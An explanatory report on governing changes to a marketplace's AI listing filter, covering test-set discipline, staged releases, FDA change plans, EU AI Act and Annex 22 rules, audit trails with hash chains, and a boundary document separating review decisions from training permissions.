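1. The proposer writes down the change, the reason for it, the listings it should affect and the results that would count as failure.
2. The privacy lead checks that the marketplace may use the data, both to train a model and to rehearse the change.
3. A custodian runs the new version on a fixed test set that the people who built it have never seen.
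4. Engineers replay recent listings, and reviewers blindly relabel those whose outcome changes.
5. Someone other than the proposer reads the results for each group of sellers and approves or rejects one exact version.
6. After any shadow run, the software applies the new version to a small random share of sellers.
7. Staff monitor audits, appeals and complaints against the limits in the proposal.
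8. If a result crosses a limit, the duty manager restores the previous version without waiting for permission.

Because the test set is fixed, staff can use it to compare this version with one from last year. The replay uses recent listings, so it covers the tricks that sellers use now.

Every use of a fixed test set makes it a little less reliable. Suppose engineers build 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and test them all on the same 500 cases. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 92.5% by luck. An engineer who picks that version and reports its score will report an improvement of about 2.5 percentage points, even though its true accuracy is still 90%.

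The PIC/S draft would have manufacturers record which data they tested on, when and how many times. They can collect test data after training has finished or set it aside before training starts. If they set it aside, developers must never have had access to it, a log should record who opens or changes it, and no copies should exist elsewhere. A small company may not have enough staff to keep everyone who has seen the test data out of training. In that case, someone who may have seen it can work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't. This safeguard is weaker, but a marketplace with three engineers could manage it.

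The draft also says that an expert in the process should set the pass marks before testing starts, and that these may differ between subgroups. With a limit of 2% on harmless listings newly blocked in any group, the rule in the sword example would have failed, however large its net gain.

A separate approver helps because someone who has spent a month on a rule usually wants to see it go live. The approver has to name an exact version. Otherwise an engineer could make a small fix after approval, and the marketplace would release a version that nobody had tested.

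In a limited release, staff would quickly notice if the software crashed or blocked everything, but rarer faults are harder to find. If the software applies the sword rule to 5% of sellers, it will handle about 100 blade listings a week and change the outcome of about three. Staff would see fewer than one wrongly blocked foam sword a week on average, whereas the replay found 15 at once. The software should randomly select sellers rather than individual listings, so that one seller's identical swords don't get different results.

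To roll back a change, staff need the old version installed and able to read any data the new one has written. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, in the AI Act newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, argues that a fallback nobody has tested is only an assumption. Staff should therefore rehearse the rollback as well.

The marketplace also needs a list of every case the new version decided, so that staff can recheck the decisions, remove any penalties and keep mistaken outcomes out of training data.

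### Change plans that the FDA reviews in advance

Makers of medical devices may also need to submit a new application to the regulator when they change a device's software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them seek approval for some changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its final guidance for devices that use AI, recommends a plan with three parts. The example below uses an invented device that checks X-rays for collapsed lungs.

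| Part of the plan | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends to make | Retrain the model on images from two new makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, validate and introduce them | Test on 600 new images labelled by two radiologists; release only if the model finds 90% of collapsed lungs on every make |
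| Impact assessment | The likely effects of the changes | Retraining could make the model worse on older scanners, so the maker tests those too |

The FDA reviews the plan along with the application to sell the device. Once it has authorised both, the maker can introduce the planned changes without a new application. Ballard Spahr, a law firm, notes that this applies to each "covered" change. If the maker of the invented device wanted it to detect broken ribs as well, the plan wouldn't cover that change, and the maker would have to follow the FDA's ordinary rules for modified devices.

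FDA slides on a 2024 draft for medical devices in general list pre-defined acceptance criteria as part of the protocol. Setting the criteria in advance stops the maker from quietly lowering the pass mark after a disappointing result. But any such plan depends on foresight. If the pass mark is too low, or the test images leave out an important group of patients, every later update can pass and still do harm.

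A similar plan could suit companies that change their models too often for a person to approve each version. Nobody could relabel cases for every release in Cursor's five-hour cycle, but someone outside the training team could approve the signals, the tests, the pass marks and the conditions for stopping the cycle, then check a sample of releases against them.

### The AI Act on learning and change

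The EU's AI Act applies many of its strictest requirements to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A filter for marketplace listings probably isn't high-risk, but the Act covers the same two problems, feedback loops and changes after approval.

Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. EU AI Regulation Decoded explains that these systems must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence their future inputs. The newsletter's example is a recruitment tool that receives outcomes only for the candidates it advanced, which is a case of the selective-labels problem.

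It is less clear whether this duty covers a model that engineers retrain every three months and promote by hand. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". On a narrow reading, this excludes a manually promoted model, even though its old decisions can bias its new training data in the same way.

For other changes, the main question is whether they are a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment (the process of showing that the system meets the high-risk requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

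Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. This resembles the plan that a device maker submits to the FDA. The FDA reviews that plan, but for recruitment software and most other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

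*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), discusses some difficult cases. The series received support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft. In one case, a retailer's human resources department retrains its recruitment tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and the tool's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, the department lowers the cut-off for the shortlist without changing the model or its code. Both changes can affect who gets a job, even though they look like maintenance, and the Act doesn't clearly settle whether either is substantial. CERRE also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which affects how many later changes will need a new one.

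A planned change to one system can also cause problems in others that nobody has modified. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may receive inputs outside the range its maker tested. A rehearsal that includes only the updated system would miss this, so the hospital would have to run past patients' data through both.

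The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The definition of a substantial modification has applied since February 2025. The postponement doesn't list the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but Article 43 assessments test systems against the postponed requirements, so the article probably has little practical effect before the new dates.

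Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives the owner of an old system a reason to avoid improving it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The 2026 regulation could also make it easier to check results by group. Companies sometimes need sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find out whether a change harms one group. The new Article 4a allows them to process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they meet the listed safeguards. For systems outside the high-risk category, the article mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs.

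In June 2026, according to CERRE, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until they appear, a provider that keeps a written plan and a record of each replay can at least explain why it treated a change as routine.

### Annex 22 and models that keep learning

The draft Annex 22 is stricter than the FDA's guidance or the AI Act. It covers AI in medicine manufacturing where a model directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these critical uses, it says manufacturers should not use models that learn continuously and automatically. It also rules out models that can give different answers to identical inputs, as well as generative AI and large language models.

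Manufacturers could still retrain a model, but they would do so away from the production line, then document the new version and assess whether it needs retesting. They would have to fully justify any decision not to retest. The same would apply to changes in the surrounding process, including the objects a model inspects, so a new bottle shape could trigger a retest even if the software had not changed.

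A frozen model is easier to test because the version that passed the tests is the one running on the production line. But it can't adapt if a lamp dims or a supplier changes the glass, so the draft also calls for regular monitoring of the model's performance and inputs. GMP Publishing reported that many respondents to the consultation opposed banning particular technologies and preferred rules based on risk.

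These rules are not final. Consultation on the draft ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, and IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, found that no adopted text had replaced it by August 2026. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, a notice for an EMA workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, said that the agency was reassessing the exclusion of adaptive and generative models. The rules on test data may well be kept even if that exclusion is dropped, since they are useful both for the models the draft covers and for those it excludes.

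### The cost of delay

A known error stays live while staff carry out all these checks. If the full process takes three weeks, the marketplace will publish about 126 weapon listings that the "battle ready" rule would have blocked. Releasing the rule at once would have blocked about 54 harmless listings, 45 of them from prop makers. Many people would rather block those harmless listings than publish the weapon listings.

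As a third option, the policy owner can hold "battle ready" listings for review while the full route continues. This sends reviewers about 60 more listings a week, which takes five hours at five minutes each. It keeps most of the weapons off the site without blocking every foam sword. A temporary hold works for a rule because staff can limit it to certain listings. It is harder for a retrained model, whose changes may be scattered across the whole site.

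Delay can also encourage people to avoid the process. If correcting a spelling mistake in a message to sellers takes three weeks, engineers will describe larger changes as spelling corrections. Only changes that need the full process should go through it.

Ballerini (2026), in *Human-In-The-Loop In AI Validation And Control*, suggests three criteria for deciding when people should review an AI system's outputs: the impact of a mistake, the uncertainty of the result and how easily a person can understand it. These criteria also work reasonably well for changes to the system, although how easily staff can undo a change matters too.

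| Change | Suggested route | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Full | Nobody can tell from the weights which cases will change |
| Supplier replaces the underlying model | Full | The marketplace didn't choose or test the change |
| Rule that blocks a whole type of listing | Full, with a temporary hold if urgent | One mistake affects many sellers |
| Assistant gains the power to issue refunds | Full | Money may be hard to recover |
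| Small threshold change | Replay first, then full if many outcomes change | The effect depends on how many scores lie near the threshold |
| One exact image added to a bank | Two reviewers and later random checks | The scope is narrow and staff can remove the image |
| Spelling correction in a message to sellers | One colleague | It decides no cases |
| Return to the previous approved version | Immediate, with review afterwards | Staff have already tested it |

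The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much review it needs. Raising the lower threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 changes only one number, and an engineer could do it in 25 steps of 0.01, each too small to require the full approval route. Staff should therefore compare each new version with the last one that went through the full route, rather than with the version just before it.

An automatic replay can help sort changes, since software can run one overnight and count how many outcomes differ. But a low count doesn't always mean a change is safe. A rule about hairbrushes might change nothing in last year's archive because nobody had yet tried to sell a knife hidden in one. When the archive has few cases of the kind a change is meant to affect, staff should add invented ones and start with a hold instead of a block.

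## Audit trails and the documents that state the boundary

By the time a new rule goes live, a reviewer has made decisions on some listings, the privacy lead has permitted training on some of the records, and the policy owner has approved the rule. An audit trail records these decisions in order, including who or what made each one, the evidence it was based on and the authority under which it was made. A boundary document sets out in advance what staff may do with each type of data and who may change those permissions.

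### Three kinds of event

The trail has a separate type of event for review decisions, training permissions and rule changes. Promoting a new model counts as a rule change, since it also alters how the marketplace treats future listings. For the letter opener, the three events might look like this:

| Field | Review decision | Training permission | Rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | R-4471 | P-312 | C-58 |
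| Time | 4 March 2026, 10:42 | 18 March 2026, 15:05 | 2 June 2026, 09:00 |
| Actor | Reviewer 17 | Privacy lead | Policy owner |
| Authority | Reviewer role: one household blade at a time | Data policy: the marketplace's own models | Weapons policy: all rules on blades |
| Model and rule version | Model 12, rules 31 | Weapons model, version 13 onwards | Rules 32, in place of rules 31 |
| Evidence shown | Listing, score, policy clause, seller's message and close-up | Purpose assessment and staff agreement | 12 exceptions, 8 refusals, replay results |
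| Reason | Seller confirmed that the blade is blunt | Close to the original purpose of checking listings | Reviewers kept asking for a photograph of the edge |
| Scope | This listing, while its title and photographs stay the same | Title, original photographs and approval | Every new letter opener listing |
| Expiry | 4 March 2027, or when the seller edits the listing | 18 March 2028 | Review due 2 June 2027 |

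Existing standards cover some of these fields. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, under which the record should include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. The list omits the scope and the expiry date, without which nobody can later tell a one-off approval from a standing rule.

The authority field is separate from the actor because a name alone doesn't establish that the person was allowed to decide. The privacy association IAPP warns that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, when the evidence should include the reviewer's name, her authority to decide and the escalation route. Authority can also pass from one person to another during a case. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and model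 versions don't record these handovers or who made the final decision. So if the reviewer escalates the letter opener, the trail should include a second review event in her manager's name.

The software should fill in the evidence field from what was on the reviewer's screen. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Royce Priem notes that nobody can reconstruct what a reviewer saw unless the system captured it at the time. The thread contains opinions, and two contributors promote their own frameworks, but Priem's point applies to a marketplace where sellers can replace their photographs the next day.

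Research designs usually combine the events differently. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log that records human approvals, waivers and attestations alongside training runs and deployments. It uses the same "approval" event for authorising a dataset and for approving a model's release, and the event's scope shows what was approved. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) identifies more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions and proposes another, which includes a record of any human override. The marketplace could adapt either design, but separate event types make it harder for software to mistake one approval for another.

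### Why one event can't stand in for another

Software should never create one type of event just because another has occurred. If it turned the reviewer's approval into a training permission, it would put her name on a decision she never considered and had no authority to make.

The events can also change independently. Suppose a buyer complains in May that the letter opener is sharp, and a second reviewer reverses the approval. The permission to train on the title and photographs still stands, and the next training set should include them with the corrected label. If the seller then objects to training, the privacy lead withdraws the permission, but this does not affect whether the seller may sell the item.

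Withdrawing a rule shouldn't automatically reverse the decisions it made. A bad rule on hairbrushes might have blocked 300 harmless listings and 40 listings for knives disguised as hairbrushes. If the software restored everything when the policy owner withdrew the rule, it would put the knives back on sale. Staff need to recheck the listings and record new decisions, although one event can cover a whole batch.

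One event can still prompt another. A reversed approval might open a task for the policy owner, who then decides whether the rule needs to change.

### Following one listing forward

If the blade does turn out to be sharp, staff need to find everything that relied on the first approval. The trail might give this history:

1. R-4471 approves the listing and creates an exception, which lets the seller renew it without another review.
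2. P-312 permits training on the title, original photographs and approval.
3. On 1 April, engineers build dataset D-14. It includes those three parts but leaves out the private message and the reviewer's note.
4. Training run T-14 uses the dataset to produce model 13.
5. C-51 promotes model 13 on 27 April, and the model begins to score new listings.
6. The proposal for a rule on edge photographs cites R-4471 as one of its 12 exceptions, and C-58 approves the rule.

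Staff can now end the exception, correct the label before the next build, and tell the policy owner that one of her 12 exceptions was a mistake. The rule can probably stay, because a required photograph of the edge would have exposed this blade too.

Each event stores links only to earlier events, because later ones don't exist yet when the software writes it. To trace forward from R-4471, the software searches for events that link to it, then for events that link to those. This works only if datasets and training runs have their own identifiers, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends.

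The trace can't show how much the letter opener affected model 13. As Ojewale and colleagues point out, an audit trail establishes the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another.

### Following one rule backward

If a seller asks why she now needs to photograph the edge of her letter opener, staff start with the live rule and follow its link to C-58, which names the policy owner and the version the owner approved. From there they can reach the replay results, the proposal and the 20 reviews behind it, including the 8 in which reviewers refused an exception. They can also see whether one lenient reviewer granted most of the exceptions.

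*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library built for this kind of search. The library records source documents, retrievals, data transformations, model outputs, decisions and human sign-offs as events. Given a conclusion, it follows the links back and lists the evidence in order. In the slowest case tested, a single chain of 100,000 events, this took about a tenth of a second.

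Without such links, staff have to search several systems by hand. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which model version, instructions and approvals were in force at the time, but those details are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

### Two checks a team can run

Staff can use the trail to look for decisions that nobody made. The first check lists training examples with no valid permission:

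unpermitted examples = examples in the training set − examples with a valid permission

Someone with authority must have granted the permission before engineers built the dataset, and the permission must have met the usual conditions for purpose and expiry on the day they built it. Suppose engineers check a training set of 8,000 examples and find 240 with expired permissions, 110 with permissions for a different model and 50 with no permission. They should remove all 400, or 5% of the set, before training.

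The second check lists live rules that nobody approved:

unapproved rules = rule versions now live − rule versions with an approval event

If the marketplace has 1,200 live rules, the check might find 9 with no approval and 14 that someone edited after approval. The policy owner has to decide what to do with all 23, because switching them off automatically could allow many weapons listings onto the site.

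Both checks must start from the training files and the running system, because staff who start from the log will miss any rule that someone added without logging it.

Software can also prevent some of these failures. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a stricter version of their log for high-risk systems could require approval before any deployment. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes automated checks for related faults, such as missing fields and log entries not linked to a system version.

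Neither check can show whether an approver thought about the decision. If the privacy lead approved 8,000 records in one click without reading the assessment, every example would pass.

### How a hash chain works

The checks are only as reliable as the audit trail, and someone who trained on the wrong records might edit the trail. Append-only storage lets software add events but not change or delete them. If staff record the wrong expiry date, they correct it by adding a new event that cites the original.

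A hash chain makes later edits detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any piece of data into a string of 256 bits, and changing even one character of the data produces a completely different string. For event number i, the software stores:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous event. The first event has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value.

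Suppose event 2 records permission to train on the seller's private message as "refused", and an engineer later changes this to "granted". When an auditor recalculates h(2), the result no longer matches the stored value. If the engineer replaces h(2) as well, h(3) stops matching because it depends on h(2). To hide the change, the engineer has to recalculate every later hash.

Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted and inserted events in 2,000 random trials, and the check detected every change. That result follows from the mathematics, so it mainly confirms that the code works. The method adds little delay. Recording took about 22 microseconds per event, and checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds.

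A basic hash chain can't detect events missing from the end of a log, because the earlier part is still a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a prototype for screen-sharing assistants, reports that its check accepts a truncated log, or even an empty one. Ojewale and colleagues say that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor knows what the latest hash should be.

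Someone who controls the storage can also rewrite an event and recalculate the rest of the chain. The marketplace can guard against both problems by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. An engineer could then alter only that day's events without the auditor noticing.

A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false from the start. If two reviewers share a password, the chain will preserve the wrong name. It also won't show a gap where nobody logged an event. The marketplace can reduce the risk of unlogged decisions by having the software publish a listing only after the log confirms that it has saved the decision, but then reviewers can't publish anything while the log is down. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies how to make that confirmation reliable and the trade-offs involved.

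Staff should also compare totals from separate systems. If the listings database contains 600 reviewed listings for a day and the trail has only 594 review events, six events are missing.

### What regulators ask companies to log

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, covers both overrides of AI decisions and their later effects. Its *Human review*, part of a toolkit for organisations that use AI, tells them to record each override, the reason for it, and what the reviewer considered in reaching the final decision.

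On the same page, the ICO calls for documented controls to prevent human reviewers from introducing errors into the AI system's future decisions. This comes close to requiring the separation between review and training, although the ICO doesn't mention a separate training permission. It does expect a system's provider and the company using it to keep separate review processes. It also expects a way to re-review decisions, for example after finding "one rogue human reviewer". If that reviewer had decided 900 listings, the marketplace could trace each one to the datasets and rules it affected.

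The ICO suggests an optional test called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The marketplace should mark these test cases so that the false information never enters a training set.

The EU AI Act is less specific about human decisions. Its Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must identify the people who verified the results but need not record their reasons.

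The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Paragraph 6 of *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, and data protection law can override the minimum. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed these three articles along with the other high-risk requirements, but didn't reword them. None of the three requires a hash chain or similar protection, although Solozobov describes the required logs as "tamper-resistant".

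Six months would be too short for the marketplace's filter even if these duties never apply to it. If staff deleted the March review in September, they couldn't trace the label it supplied to model 13, which might still be in use, or the rule approved in June.

A company can keep every required log and still be unable to show that anyone effectively oversaw the system. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the duty to keep records without helping to show that the company met the separate duty of human oversight in Article 14. For example, a log of 600 approvals doesn't show that reviewers saw enough evidence to reject any of them.

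### Proof drills

Organisations can test their records by rebuilding a single case. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, March 2026), Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that they do this regularly. Staff from several teams would pick one recent case that an AI system influenced and assemble a small file that an outsider could follow.

Bouzoukas, a technology leader writing in a personal capacity, lists four requirements. For the letter opener, the file would contain:

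- what happened, including the listing, the score, the hold, the approval and the time of each
- the system in force, including the model version, thresholds, rules and approvals for recent changes
- the evidence that shaped the outcome, including where the close-up came from
- the people responsible, the checks they made and any later changes, with reasons

He suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some workflows and says the limit should depend on the risk. Staff missing the limit doesn't prove wrongdoing, but someone should fix the gap and run the drill again. For this topic, the marketplace should add a fifth item, a list of every training set and rule that used the case.

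The article offers an invented example and no results from real drills. Drills take little effort to try, but a few successes would prove little. If staff couldn't rebuild 10% of cases, there would still be a 28% chance that 12 monthly drills on random cases would all succeed. Someone outside the teams should pick the cases, since staff would naturally choose tidy ones.

### GAZE and its reviewer statistics

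Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GAZE*, describe a working system with much of this detail. Their employer, Centific, built it to prepare long videos for training world models, which learn to predict how physical scenes change. AI models flag material such as personal information, nudity and people who may be underage. A reviewer then accepts the suggested action, adjusts it or overrides it with a justification.

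Each interaction creates an audit record with the time, the reviewer's ID, a hash of the item, its state before and after, and a code for the reason. The exported files also list the model versions, thresholds, reviewers and software build. If someone later finds an unblurred face, these records should show who approved the clip and which detector missed the face. Krishna and colleagues measured how much reviewing time the system saved, but they don't report testing whether an error can be traced through the records.

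Centific also records how long reviewers spend on each item, how much they edit and how often they override. It uses these statistics for "continuous calibration without retraining individual modules". Staff can therefore respond to a high override rate by investigating the detector, without training it on the overrides.

The separation is only partial. A fixed share of accepted items goes to a second reviewer who can't see the first decision, and disagreements lead to small changes in the thresholds. Those changes affect future videos, so the three-event design would require a separate approval for each change. Krishna and colleagues don't describe any such approval. They also plan to add "continuous learning from human reviewer overrides", for which Centific would need a training permission that the current audit record doesn't contain.

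### Separate stores or purpose tags

The marketplace can put its production records and training data in separate stores, or keep everything in one store and tag each record with its permitted purposes.

Separate stores are easier to secure because the account that trains models has no access to the production store. A careless query by an engineer can't retrieve private messages that were never copied to the training store. But each copy needs its own deletion schedule, and staff have to find every copy when a seller objects. Suppose the marketplace keeps four copies and each deletion independently succeeds 99% of the time. All four succeed only 96% of the time, so out of 1,000 sellers who object, about 39 will still have data in at least one copy.

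Akka, which sells software for running and training AI systems, argues in *Does training on production traffic create a compliance problem?* that with a single store, staff change one tag and the change applies to every later query. A copied training set, it says, is a second place that holds personal data, with its own retention schedule and access review. Akka's product instead trains on the same hash-chained record that auditors read.

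This is a vendor's argument for its own product, and Akka gives no evidence that its customers make fewer mistakes. The point about copies is sound, though. A more serious concern is that Akka says excluding records from training depends on retention categories and redaction policy, and doesn't mention a permission for each record. A customer would need to make sure that records it keeps for audits don't become training data by default.

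| | Separate stores | One store with purpose tags |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection | The training account can't read production records | Every query checks the tags |
| When a seller objects | Staff must delete every copy | Staff change one tag |
| Likely failure | Someone forgets a copy | A faulty filter exposes the whole store |

Separate stores tend to have frequent but small failures, whereas a single store fails rarely but may expose everything when it does. The marketplace could combine the two designs by keeping one production store with tags and giving the training account access only to a filtered view of the permitted parts. Each training run would use a temporary copy that deletes itself afterwards, and the audit trail would keep the list of record identifiers. Shadow and rehearsal results would stay in their own stores.

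### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

A complete trail would contain a lot of personal data, such as the seller's messages and photographs of his kitchen. The GDPR requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) therefore treats deletion policies as part of record-keeping, alongside model versions and the history of each dataset.

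This conflicts with append-only storage. If the seller's message is part of a chained event, deleting it breaks the chain. A common solution is to store the message elsewhere and put only its hash in the event. Nakrani's library can do this, so an auditor can confirm which file a reviewer saw without the trail containing a copy. Staff can then delete the message without breaking the chain.

A hash doesn't hide short or predictable data. If the message contained only a ten-digit phone number, a computer could hash all ten billion possibilities within minutes and find the match. The software should add a long random value to the message before hashing it, store that value with the message and delete both together.

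After the deletion, the trail still proves that the reviewer saw a particular file, but nobody can open that file to judge whether she was right. The marketplace might keep messages until the deadline for appeals has passed, and the time, names and versions for several years. It can also record less about routine cases. Solozobov proposes brief records for all decisions, fuller ones for a sample, and complete evidence where the stakes are high. In the example of 10,000 listings, the marketplace could save full evidence for the 600 flagged listings and the random audits, and only the score and versions for the rest.

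Reviewers have privacy interests too. An audit trail that records how long each decision takes helps engineers exclude hurried labels, but a manager could use the same data to discipline slow staff. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs shouldn't legitimise surveillance of workers, and recommend recording who reads the logs.

A duty to keep a record for an audit doesn't include permission to train on it. Suppose a seller asks a marketplace to delete his messages while he is suing it over a blocked listing. The marketplace may have to keep them for the court case, but training on them would be a separate purpose. Audit records are also a poor source of training data, because they are meant to preserve mistakes, disputed decisions and material that staff have already refused to use.

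### A one-page boundary document

The boundary document turns all this into defaults that staff can look up. For the marketplace, it might read:

*Boundary document, version 3. Owner: privacy lead. In force from 1 November 2026.*

*A review outcome decides one listing. It does not permit training or change a rule. Staff may use data that this page doesn't list only for the case it came from.*

| Data type | Default use | Who may change this | Evidence required | Review date |
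|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public listing text and photographs | Decide the case; train our weapons model if permission is in force | Privacy lead | Purpose assessment and notice to sellers | May 2027 |
| Private messages and close-ups | Decide the case and any appeal | Privacy lead, with legal advice | New assessment, notice to sellers and a redaction test | February 2027 |
| Review outcomes and reason codes | Decide the case; train our weapons model if permission is in force | Privacy lead, with reviewers' representatives | Staff agreement and error rate from a blind sample | May 2027 |
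| Reviewers' notes | Decide the case and any appeal | Privacy lead | Check for sellers' private information | February 2027 |
| Reviewers' timing and workload | Exclude hurried labels; plan staffing | Operations manager, with reviewers' representatives | Written reason and a limit on access | February 2027 |
| Exceptions | Apply to the named listing; support proposals for rules | Policy owner | Refused exceptions and a replay | May 2027 |
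| Shadow and rehearsal results | Compare versions | Policy owner and privacy lead together | Independent labels and a new permission | August 2027 |
| Audit trail | Investigate cases and answer regulators | Privacy lead, with legal advice | Legal assessment | November 2027 |

If a review date passes without a decision, training on that type of data stops until someone approves it again. Staff can still use the data to decide cases and appeals.

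The page is short because the details belong in other documents, which have to agree with it. A model card, which describes a model's purpose, data and limitations, should name the dataset and the version of the boundary document that applied when engineers built it. Ojewale and colleagues note that such cards only describe a model at one moment, so staff need the audit trail to follow later changes. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes Recital 71 of the AI Act, under which documentation for high-risk systems should cover the data and the training and testing processes, and stay up to date.

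Vendor contracts matter more, because the marketplace's own page doesn't bind another company. If the contract lets the vendor use customer data "to improve its services", the vendor may train on outcomes that the page reserves for the marketplace. The contract should repeat the defaults and require the vendor to act on withdrawn permissions and supply a list of the marketplace's records in each training set. Article 25(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as reworded in 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems and most of their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

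Reviewers need only a few lines, preferably next to the buttons: "Your decision applies to this listing. To suggest a rule, choose Propose." If reviewers believe each click trains the model, some will decide doubtful cases based on what they want the model to learn.

### Testing whether practice matches the page

The two checks on training examples and live rules cover much of the document automatically. Staff can test the rest by trying to violate it. They can place an invented private message containing a unique phrase in the production store, then search the next training set for that phrase. In the rehearsal environment, an engineer can try to grant a training permission or change a threshold from a reviewer's account. Either attempt should fail and leave a log entry.

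Someone should also ask a few reviewers and engineers what they think happens after a review. If most of their answers don't match the page, either the instructions are unclear or the practice has changed.

If a vendor refuses to open its whole training set, the marketplace can ask for the permission events behind a random sample of 300 of its records. If all 300 are valid, the marketplace can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records lack permission. As many as 66 of the 6,650 usable records in the earlier example could still lack it. The sample has to come from the files used in training, because a list the vendor prepared for the audit might leave out the problem records.

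When a test finds a mismatch, the easiest response is to edit the page to match what people already do, and sometimes that is right because the old default was impractical. Even then, the person named in the table should make the change, with the evidence it requires, and the trail should record it as a new event. Otherwise, the engineer who copied the private messages has in effect changed the policy on them.
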